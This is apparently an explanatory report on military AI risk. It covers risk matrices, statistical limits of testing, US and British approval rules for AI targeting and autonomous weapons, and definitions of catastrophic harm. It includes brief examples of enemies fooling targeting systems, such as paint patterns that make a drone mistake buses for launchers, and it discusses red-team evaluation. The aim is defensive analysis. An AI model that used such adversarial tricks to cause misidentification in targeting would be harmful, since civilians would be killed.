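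High cut-offs do appear elsewhere. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models the civilian harm from attacking an enemy's AI, for example with malware that might also disrupt hospitals using the same data infrastructure. One of its rules calls for measures to reduce the harm only if it would be "Severe" and its probability is at least 75%. A 70% chance of severe harm would not trigger that rule, although the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions regardless.

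### When the assessor knows very little

An estimate may be low only because nobody has studied the risk closely. Blanchard and colleagues therefore grade the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak, an idea they take from the risk researcher Terje Aven. The grade depends on factors such as how much relevant data exists, whether the assumptions are sound and whether experts agree. For an autonomous weapon, the data could come from simulations, field trials and real deployments.

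A risk is rated higher when the evidence about it is weak. In one example, an assessor puts the chance of a targeting error in the lowest band, but on weak evidence. The assessor might then treat the error like an adversarial attack that strong evidence places in the 20–40% band. If the harm would be major, this would move the rating from low to high.

Moving a risk up one band whenever the evidence is weak is an improvement, because an army can no longer get a good rating by avoiding research. But the rule is still crude. Nobody has strong evidence about the chance that an AI early-warning system would help to start a nuclear war, so every such system would move up one band, whether the assessor's original guess was one in a million or 19%.

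### How much risk would a community accept?

The matrix measures a risk but does not settle whether anyone should take it. For that, Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who devised it to describe how judges weigh one principle against another:

weight = (interference with a principle × the principle's general value) ÷ (importance of the military interest × that interest's general value)

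The community should protect the principle and tolerate little risk from the weapon if the result is high, but it can tolerate more risk if the result is low.

The formula takes scores, perhaps on a scale such as 2, 4 and 16. Suppose a community values the principle of distinction and national security equally, so those two terms cancel. If the radar-hunting drone scores 4 for interfering with distinction and 16 for military importance, the result is 0.25, and the community might accept it. A drone that hunts people might score 16 for interference and 4 for importance, for a result of 4, which is a reason to refuse it.

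A general who expects the second drone to win the war would give it 16 for importance, and the result would fall to 1. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers, partly because people might see them as arbitrary. They are right, but without numbers the formula is mostly useful for identifying the factors in dispute.

The interference score also depends largely on the risk level, so a bad estimate of likelihood carries through to the final answer. Unless the community caps the score for military importance, a large enough benefit can outweigh any interference. British regulators reserve their top region for risks that benefits cannot normally justify, whereas in Alexy's formula "unacceptable" is always the result of a comparison.

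### What is wrong with risk matrices

Some of these problems affect risk matrices in general. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that national and international standards, including the American Military Standard 882C, encouraged organisations to adopt risk matrices, but that little research had tested whether the matrices improve decisions.

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a worse rating than a larger one. When the most severe harms are also the least frequent, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

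Weapons tend to fit that last description, because small errors are fairly common and errors that start wars are very rare. Suppose one drone has a 19% chance of killing 200 people, and another has a 65% chance of slightly injuring two. If 200 deaths count as major harm and the injuries as light, the first drone is low risk on the matrix and the second is high risk. A defence ministry that spent its safety budget according to the matrix would therefore start with the second drone, even though the first would kill 38 people on average and the second would cause 1.3 minor injuries.

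Cox also objects that nobody can sort uncertain consequences into severity categories objectively, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. An army that wants to field a drone could therefore choose the lower rating without lying.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Blanchard and colleagues mention "fuzzy" categories, in which a harm can be partly serious and partly major, and continuous scales with bands to show uncertainty. Either would remove the sudden jump at 20%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper, goes further, arguing for fully quantitative assessment that replaces labels with probability distributions.

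Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, keep the matrix but build it on probabilistic forecasts, and add a scoring method to check how well the resulting warnings performed. A weather bureau can do this because it issues forecasts all the time and soon finds out whether the storm came, but nobody has a comparable record of wars started by AI.

Without such a record, assessors usually turn to experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that this may be necessary for rare and severe risks from advanced AI, but warns that researchers have not explored the limits of expert judgment enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that people working on catastrophic AI risk disagree about how the scenarios would unfold as well as about the numbers, which makes it difficult to set thresholds.

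### Sisson's model of an AI-powered crisis

The political scientist Melanie Sisson argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them. She wrote the piece for an unofficial US–China dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. Initiation is the source of the crisis. It may be a technical failure, such as an error in the AI model or a signal distorted by natural interference, or a government's use of AI to disrupt or destroy something, deliberately or by accident. Action is what other states see the system do. Effect is the resulting damage to people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. Response is what the injured state does next, which could range from repairing the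 damage to retaliating.

A robot patrol boat might mistake a fishing boat for an attacker, fire on it and kill six people. Another government might then send armed drones in response. If the drones also use AI, they can fail too, and the crisis may escalate.

The example shows why the probability is so hard to estimate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, breaks the expected loss from an AI failure into the chance of the failure, the chance that it gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. Each needs its own evidence. Engineers could run thousands of trials to see how often the patrol boat misidentifies fishing boats, but they cannot stage thousands of crises to see how often a foreign government retaliates.

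Sisson offers three ways to rank the causes of a crisis, so that governments can decide which to tackle first:

- by risk, meaning probability multiplied by seriousness;
- by the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis;
- by technical maturity, meaning how soon a system will be ready for military use.

Governments could combine any of these with the expected severity of harm to civilians. Sisson sees no reason to trust one more than the others, but does not think uncertainty excuses inaction.

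Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese delegation, likes the four phases but criticizes all three rankings. He finds the risk formula attractive in principle, but says there is too little data on real military AI failures to calculate the probability. He considers simulated scenarios more feasible, although they will leave out futures that nobody foresees. He thinks maturity is the most practical basis, but ranking by it could miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use.

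Sun therefore proposes a hybrid in which governments concentrate on mature systems while still monitoring emerging ones. Because current ratings rely mostly on subjective expert opinion, Sun also wants standardised assessments based on data, and suggests logging errors by type and impact. Colin Kahl, writing from the American side, proposes a joint US–Chinese classification of failures and incidents, but acknowledges that openness about military AI may reveal weaknesses to an opponent.

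Another weakness of counting scenarios is that the total depends on how finely the analyst divides them. "A swarm attacks the wrong ship" is one scenario, but it becomes three if the analyst lists bad weather, jamming and faulty maps separately.

Sun's hybrid is a sensible way to set the agenda for talks, but it doesn't identify which systems are too dangerous to build, because a system can be close to deployment and fairly harmless. Sisson would probably agree, since she replied that her model is meant to help people lay the groundwork for cooperation, not "to prove or to predict".

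### What testing can establish

Testing can replace guesses with evidence. If a system has a failure rate of *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For more than about 30 trials, this value of *p* is close to 3/*n*.

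If a targeting program makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a mistake would happen less than 5% of the time. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects does not prove that a treatment has none.

The number of trials grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. The figures below all follow from the same formula.

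| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

As a rule of thumb, an army needs three times as many failure-free trials as planned uses before it can be confident that a system will average less than one failure over those uses. If it expects to use the system 10,000 times, it needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. This is feasible for software that reads stored images but very expensive for a missile.

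Testing whether a system meets the most demanding safety standards would take far too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing a single copy until it could be expected to fail would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

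Software that an army seldom needs and can test quickly is an exception. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Missile-warning software is a poor candidate, even though real attacks are rare, because it also has to interpret sensor data continuously without raising a false alarm, and its testers would have to simulate the attacks. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which reviewed twenty years of work on this problem, found that faster computers had made huge simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether testers could trust the simulation and the method of deciding which answers were right.

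An army also cannot solve this problem by adding a second check and multiplying the probabilities, because that works only if the two checks fail independently. If a program and the officer who reviews its work each miss 1 mistake in 1,000, independence would mean that only one in a million gets past both. But the same decoy may fool both of them, and the officer may trust the program. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that when failures may be related in any way, testing the components separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system.

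### Why war weakens the bound

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand trials against the same three decoys on the same range provide much weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials.

In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting program that had done well under ideal conditions. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reported that the program had learned to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle, and performed poorly when it had to find several from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%. Image recognition is much better now, but armies still have fewer pictures of enemy missile launchers than car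 companies have of pedestrians.

Secrecy can also make tests differ from real use. Breaking Defense's *Networks & Digital Warfare* (2026) reported that participants in a US Air Force command-and-control experiment normally worked on real networks with real performance data, but that both were classified.

An intelligent opponent undermines the bound on the failure rate more than any of these problems. Suppose a certain pattern of paint always makes a drone mistake a bus for a missile launcher. If the pattern appears in 1 of every 10,000 test scenes, it causes a failure rate of 0.01% in testing. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every bus near the front, the failure rate for those buses is 100%. The tests measured the average failure rate correctly, but the enemy has since changed the conditions. Software updates and online learning can also make test results outdated.

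Testers can partly make up for the limits of routine testing by attacking a system as an enemy would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that skilled attacks can be far more informative than routine tests. If a team would break 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a system is dangerous to one-ninth of their previous value. By contrast, 520 routine trials without a failure would cut the odds that a system fails once in 1,000 uses, rather than once in 2,000, by less than a quarter.

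But such a team is useful only if it knows roughly what the enemy will try. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests for AI models and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Better methods for assessing weapons may come from *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) that runs until June 2028.

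An army may not need an exact failure rate for everyday mistakes. The US National Academies expect users to compare an AI system's performance with their own before they had it. A few thousand realistic trials could show whether a program confuses trucks with buses more often than a human analyst does. But trials could not compare their risks of starting a nuclear war, because that would happen too rarely with either one.

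### Can severity set the limit by itself?

If nobody can estimate the likelihood of harm, a government could base its limits on severity alone. Srivastava's framework does something like this by classing a system as high-consequence if the harm could be severe or irreversible, whatever safeguards are in place. One advantage is that severity sometimes depends on physical facts that an inspector can check. For example, an inspector can confirm that a drone carries a two-kilogram warhead, and the warhead stays that size even if the software that keeps the drone inside a fixed area fails.

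Even so, people have trouble agreeing on a severity scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, raised its threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion during piloting, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. That left a $50 billion loss in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Military thresholds can be much lower, and the US military's safety standard counts a single death as catastrophic.

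A more serious problem is that almost any military system has a catastrophic worst case if the chain of events is long enough. The robot patrol boat could start a war that ends in a nuclear exchange, but so could a faulty fuel gauge on an ordinary ship. If the worst imaginable outcome determines a system's level, almost every system belongs in the top level, which makes that level useless.

Assessors therefore need some way to exclude far-fetched chains of events, which means considering likelihood again. They can ask whether the system could cause the disaster directly, or only if several other people also made bad decisions. That is easier to answer than whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. An AI that can launch nuclear missiles clearly belongs in the top level, and the fuel gauge clearly does not. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles falls in between. A disaster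 would require someone to believe a false alarm, but that might be only one person with a few minutes to decide.

The warning software also shows the main weakness of judging by severity alone. A nuclear war would be just as terrible if a tired human operator raised the false alarm. Banning the software is a good idea if it makes more such mistakes than the operator, but makes war more likely if it makes fewer. Severity alone cannot distinguish these cases. Judging by severity works best for cases like autonomous nuclear launch, where a government can keep humans in charge of the decision and has little reason to think that doing so makes an accidental war more likely.

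Someone has to decide about the warning software without knowing the probability, and whether to err on the side of caution is a moral question that more testing won't settle. Littlewood and Strigini faced a similar problem with civilian software whose safety requirements went beyond what anyone could demonstrate. They thought its users could deploy it with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or openly accept a less demanding standard. They objected to claiming that the technical evidence proved more than it did.

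## Who accepts the risk at each stage, from design to retirement?

Even when nobody can prove that a system is safe enough, somebody has to decide whether the army may use it. In practice a series of people decide, often over many years. Early on, they can change almost anything about the system but have little evidence, and their options narrow as the evidence improves.

The table follows an imaginary American program that searches drone video and intercepted phone signals and nominates buildings and vehicles as targets. An officer approves or rejects each nomination. No single document covers the whole life of such a program, so the table combines American practice with common-sense judgments about what should stop it.

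| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | What should make the risk unacceptable | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | Officials who set military requirements | Studies of the need, early legal advice | Officers would have no realistic way to check nominations | Everything |
| Design and development | The programme manager | Hazard analysis, samples of training data | The data cannot separate fighters from civilians | Nearly everything, at a cost |
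| Testing | The programme manager, on the testers' advice | Trials and simulations | Officers fail to catch the program's errors | The design, though delay is expensive |
| Purchase | The service's buying officials | Test reports, the supplier's promises | The supplier refuses the access that testers need | The contract, until the army depends on it |
| Fielding | An official whose rank depends on the risk | A list of the remaining hazards | No official will sign for what remains | The deployment |
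| Use | The commander who orders the attack | The nomination and whatever else the staff can check | There is too little time to verify the target | The next attack, but not the last one |
| Update or new theatre | The programme manager and the testers | New tests | The old tests no longer describe the program | The update, by restoring the old version |
| Sale abroad | Officials who approve arms exports | The buyer's record and plans | The buyer is unlikely to check nominations | Very little after delivery |
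| Retirement | The service that owns the program | Incident reports, comparison with alternatives | Updates have not fixed a serious fault | Future use only |

Unlike most of the others in the table, the commander cannot reverse a decision that turns out badly, and everyone listed earlier relies partly on the commander to catch their mistakes.

### The American safety standard

American engineers sort hazards using MIL-STD-882E, a standard the Department of Defense published as *System Safety* (2012). It applies to hardware and software from design to disposal, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*. The current version dates from 27 September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. 882E still seems to be the current edition, although 2024 slides hosted by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, mention 62 gaps in the standard and a possible successor, 882F.

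The standard has four categories of severity:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone a day's work, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $100,000.
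- **Negligible:** anything less.

Engineers combine the severity with one of five levels of probability to find the risk level. (A sixth level is for hazards that they have eliminated.)

| Probability over the life of an item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
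| Occasional: likely to happen at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: safe to assume it may never happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under Pentagon purchasing rules, the programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, and a high risk goes to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official in the army, navy or air force. A representative of the future users must formally agree before either senior official accepts a risk.

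In this standard, an accident is "catastrophic" if it kills even one person, a much lower threshold than in most discussions of AI. An accident that kills a mechanic is in the same category as one that destroys a city. This makes sense for a standard that engineers also apply to trucks and ejector seats, because it ensures that they take every possible death seriously. But readers already know that a targeting program could kill at least one person, so they learn nothing new when its risk is called "catastrophic".

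Unlike the British model of tolerable risk, the standard sets no level above which risk is normally forbidden. A high risk only needs a more senior official to sign for it. The acquisition executive can refuse to sign, but also has to deliver weapons on time, and the users' representative presumably wants them. Nobody in the process represents the civilians who live where the army will use the program.

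Suppose the imaginary program makes 10,000 nominations during its life, and in five cases an officer approves an attack on a family home by mistake. Fatal errors will happen "several times", which makes the risk high. To lower it to the serious level, the developers would have to make even one such error unlikely over the program's whole life, which requires an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need more than 30,000 trials without a failure to show that they had achieved that rate. An honest assessor would probably call almost any heavily used targeting program high risk.

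An assessor could avoid this conclusion by arguing that the mistaken strike isn't an accident. The standard deals with mishaps, which are events that cause unintentional harm, and the officer intended to hit the house. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a better concept, "unintended engagement", which includes force against people whom commanders did not intend to target and would clearly cover the family in the house.

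### How the standard treats software

The standard's approach to software is more thoughtful than its matrix. Engineers can't estimate the chance of a software failure from historical data the way they can for a pump, so the standard bases how carefully they must examine software on how much control it has.

Software is "autonomous" if it controls dangerous equipment without any chance for someone to intervene. If its failure could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Software that only informs an operator's decisions may be "influential". Engineers must still test it in depth, but they can skip analysing the detailed design and the code.

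If a team leaves this work unfinished, the standard treats the resulting risk as high for autonomous software and medium for influential software. The programme manager can accept a medium risk without more senior approval. So if the team behind the target-nominating program classed it as influential, the programme manager, who is also responsible for its budget and schedule, could accept the risk of not having examined it properly.

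The right category depends on how the army uses the program. If officers have too little time to check nominations, the program has too much control to count as "influential", and engineers should put it in a stricter category. Even the strictest category suits modern AI poorly, because a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from training, and reading its code reveals little about it.

### The two senior reviews for autonomous weapons

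The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, adds a check for autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it before fielding.

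At the first review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will stop or request more input from its operator if it cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area. They also look for a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review.

By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and lawyers must have finished their own review. The weapon's owners need trained operators, a way to monitor changes in its surroundings and data, and proof that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

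The directive states that developers should reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires would be safe but have no military use. The directive sets no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures could in principle follow.

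Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defences are exempt from the reviews, and the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", a provision that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. An army is most tempted to cut corners when its need is urgent, so a waiver that expired after a few months would be safer than an open-ended one.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are or whether officials have rejected any dangerous weapons. In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to Breaking Defense. Four years later, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson had declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

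Neither review would cover the target-nominating program. If it is separate software and not part of a weapon, the directive does not apply. If it is part of a weapon, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, as long as the program cues targets to an operator who chooses what to attack.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, an American think tank, propose to change this. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets, and they argue that software that does this by commanding other machines should count too. Their definition would cover any such software that can act without further human intervention. This would close an important gap, but it would still exempt a program that nominates targets for officers to approve, even if they approve them too quickly to check.

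### Changes in 2026

The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the reviews. The Pentagon must now review the directive itself every year. The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for officials to submit standard testing methods for national-security AI, and called for plans for an AI test range, if money is available.

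Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, worried that the deadline was too short. In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then expel American forces.

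Congress may put the reviews into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The equivalent House committee preferred to leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate version's prospects uncertain. A separate provision would make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

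The repository could be the most useful of these ideas. An army that records near misses will find common faults long before it has enough accidents to reveal them, so the officials who accept risks could rely less on prewar tests.

### Legal review and Britain's rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States has not joined the treaty but conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

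Lawyers generally first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature, and whether its expected use would break any other rule. In Britain, military lawyers return to these questions at key points in a purchase so they can object before the design is final.

The treaty leaves each government to organise its own reviews. No international body checks them, governments need not publish them, and only a minority of states are known to conduct them systematically. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. This works well enough for a rifle, but a targeting program's behaviour may depend on data that nobody has collected yet.

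A target-nominating program probably also needs a review if commanders will rely on it to decide whom to attack, because it is then part of their method of warfare. This is debatable because the program isn't a weapon, and a state that disagrees could legally review the missile and ignore the software that chose its target.

A lawyer reviewing the program can conclude that officers could use it lawfully with enough time and training, but somebody else has to make sure they get both.

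Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across British defence, including programs that nominate targets but are not themselves weapons. Project teams have to assess ethical risks as well as safety and legality. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, who is accountable for these risks, and the most serious ones go to a higher level.

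The British approach is better suited to decision-support systems than the American directive. But like the directive, it mainly determines who must approve a risk, so a minister or general could still accept one that most people would consider outrageous.

### Does fielding outpace testing?

Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and are in effect testing it in combat. Engineers struggle to verify machine-learning systems mathematically, so they rely on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the ways a system can fail. They often can't explain why a system produced a particular output, which makes faults hard to trace.

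Human Rights Watch argues that attackers cannot meet their legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution without knowing roughly how their own system will behave. It concludes that using a poorly understood system is itself a failure to comply, even if no civilian dies. It therefore rejects the idea that an army can field a system early and withdraw it if things go wrong, and wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states adopt rules on matters such as data, reliability and human control.

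Shanahan, the general who revised Panwar's risk levels, has more confidence in existing scrutiny, and several facts support his view. American weapons already go through safety analysis, developmental and operational tests, and legal review, and many autonomous ones also go through the two senior reviews. Few civilian AI products face comparable scrutiny. An army also has a selfish reason to test its weapons, because an unreliable one may kill its own soldiers.

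Delay also carries risks. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is fielding autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. They recommend that the United States experiment in its military's own exercises rather than on a battlefield, an approach Human Rights Watch could presumably accept.

Shanahan's case is fairly strong for missiles and drones but weaker for software that nominates targets, which may not have to go through the senior reviews and may get a lighter safety analysis. Developments in 2026 also support his critics. In its memorandum, the White House tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Liang reported that the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds budget cut for its operational testing office, which would have to check the systems covered by the Senate bill.

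Human Rights Watch is right that withdrawing a system does not help the people already killed through its use. But the group's proposed moratorium may be too broad. If trials showed that a system made fewer mistakes than human analysts, and officers had time to check the targets it nominated, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

A more modest rule would require a period of silent running, in which the program nominates targets during a real operation but nobody acts on its nominations. Analysts would work as usual, and testers would later compare the program's nominations with the analysts' own. This would give the army evidence from a real enemy and real weather without exposing civilians to the program's mistakes. It would not show how officers behave once they start to trust the program, so the army would need separate exercises to test that.

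### Buying the software

An army that buys AI from a company also depends on that company to explain and maintain it. In 2025, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran tabletop exercises to explore what buyers should demand. It held one at each of five regional consultations, for Asia-Pacific; Europe and North America; the Middle East and West Asia; Africa; and Latin America and the Caribbean.

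In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina describes a fictional scenario that the participants worked through. In the procurement part, they considered AI for electronic warfare, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance and reconnaissance, and a decision-support system. They prioritized the assurances a buyer might want before signing a contract. Another part dealt with incidents after the systems were in use and how to manage a crisis.

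UNIDIR converted the priorities to a common scale to compare capabilities and regions, and found both shared patterns and differences. The results showed how much accountability depends on practical matters such as user interface design, procurement guidelines and good documentation. Participants in the wider consultations also recognised that companies decisively shape military AI through their choices about design and data and their maintenance after delivery.

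These findings are sensible but modest. Ranking assurances in a fictional scenario shows which ones people would like, but not whether a supplier could provide them or whether they would prevent accidents. Documentation is still worth insisting on. If the contract for the target-nominating program doesn't give the army records of its training data and test failures, the official who signs for the residual risk will have to guess how large it is.

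A supplier can also refuse a risk. Liang reported that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered a policy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The June memorandum goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

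Armies don't want a supplier to switch off its software during a battle, and approving changes in advance gives testers a chance to examine them. Neither concern applies when a company declines to sell its product for a dangerous purpose. The company may know the product's weaknesses better than the army does, and if it has to accept every lawful use, the army loses one of its few outside opinions.

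### What reopens an accepted risk

An official accepts the risk of a particular system in particular conditions, and both can change. Under the safety standard, someone must formally accept the risk again if engineers discover a new hazard or find that a known one is worse than they thought. Directive 3000.09 requires two new senior reviews for an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. The directive has no test for "substantially", so a programme manager under time pressure could decide that a change is too small to require new reviews.

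Software updates are the most common reason to look at the risk again. If an update changes how the target-nominating program recognises vehicles, earlier trials are no longer good evidence, and testers may need to run another 30,000. For weapons, the directive calls for automated tests and simulations, where feasible, to confirm that an update has not damaged critical safety features. But it also requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly. An army facing a new kind of decoy will want the update immediately, which will make it hard for a tester to ask for another month.

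With **online learning**, the program updates continuously instead of occasionally. Suppose it adjusts itself every night according to which nominations officers approved. If tired officers approve almost everything, the program will be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct, and it will make more of them. The directive does not prohibit online learning. An army could keep most of the benefit by collecting new data during operations but retraining and testing the program before releasing a new version.

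**A new theatre** can make an unchanged program dangerous. If the program was trained on data from a war in which fighters drove pickup trucks and civilians mostly didn't, it may nominate farmers who drive pickups as targets in the next war. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor basis for testing a system for another. Commanders should therefore treat a move to a different country as a new deployment, even if the software is identical.

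**Resale** changes who uses the weapon as well as where. The under secretary for policy approves the Pentagon's position on foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A buyer that has joined Additional Protocol I must also conduct its own legal review, since Article 36 covers acquisition. But the seller may consider the program's weaknesses secret and withhold the test data the buyer needs for that review.

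The American official who accepted the risk assumed that trained officers would check each nomination, but the buyer may not ensure this. A seller that provides regular updates has some leverage because it can threaten to stop them, but the buyer can keep using the old version. It would be better to agree on the training and checking requirements before delivery.

### Withdrawal from service

Armies usually retire a weapon because it is worn out or obsolete. Software doesn't wear out, so the target-nominating program could stay in use for years after its training data no longer matched current conditions. Somebody has to decide in advance what would end its service. For example, the army could suspend the program if its error rate in monthly checks rose above the analysts' rate, or if one of its nominations led to a strike on a protected site. The American directive requires operators to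 be able to deactivate a weapon's functions, but it doesn't set conditions like these for retiring one.

Withdrawing an AI system gets harder as the army comes to depend on it. Bondar and Mande report that in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, which generally means a long-term place in the budget. If analysts stop practising target identification while the system is in use, commanders may be unable to go back to having it done by hand. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the maintenance of essential military skills. An army that wants to be able to withdraw a system also needs to pay some people to keep doing the job by hand.

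After the program is switched off, its old nominations may remain on target lists, other systems may have been trained on its output, and foreign buyers may still have copies of the program. The owner should trace and recheck the nominations first, because someone could still act on them.

Withdrawal was also on the agenda of the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch had urged states to start work there on common good practices for testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after an attack. But informal exchanges cannot create binding rules. These do not appear to have produced an agreed list of reasons for withdrawal, so for now each army decides for itself when to stop using a system.

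## Which risks of military AI count as catastrophic?

An army can learn from a faulty system and withdraw it, as long as the first bad mistake is small enough to recover from. People who want to ban some military AI outright usually argue that certain failures, which they call catastrophic, would be too large to recover from. They disagree about how large a failure must be to count. Under the American safety standard, a single death is catastrophic, while some AI researchers reserve their worst category for human extinction.

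### Four ways to define a catastrophe

The simplest test is the number of deaths. It needs a threshold and a rule about which deaths to add together. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, and an air force carries out 500 strikes that kill ten civilians each. The harm is catastrophic if the assessor adds up the deaths across the whole campaign, but not if they assess each strike separately.

Irreversibility is another possible test. Taken literally, it would count every fatal shooting as catastrophic, so it works better as a test of whether a society could recover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

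An assessor could also ask whether the harm would spread beyond anyone's control. A contagious pathogen would meet this test, and so would some malware. The American and British governments say the Russian military released the NotPetya malware in 2017. It was aimed mainly at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, and a widely quoted estimate puts the damage at $10 billion. Few people would put NotPetya in the same class as a nuclear war, which suggests that uncontrolled spread alone does not make a harm catastrophic.

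Under the strictest test, a risk is catastrophic only if it threatens the survival of a society or of humanity. This is too strict for a law on weapons because it would exclude a nuclear bomb dropped on one city in a large country.

| Example | Over 1,000 deaths | Society could not recover | Spreads beyond control | Threatens a society's survival |
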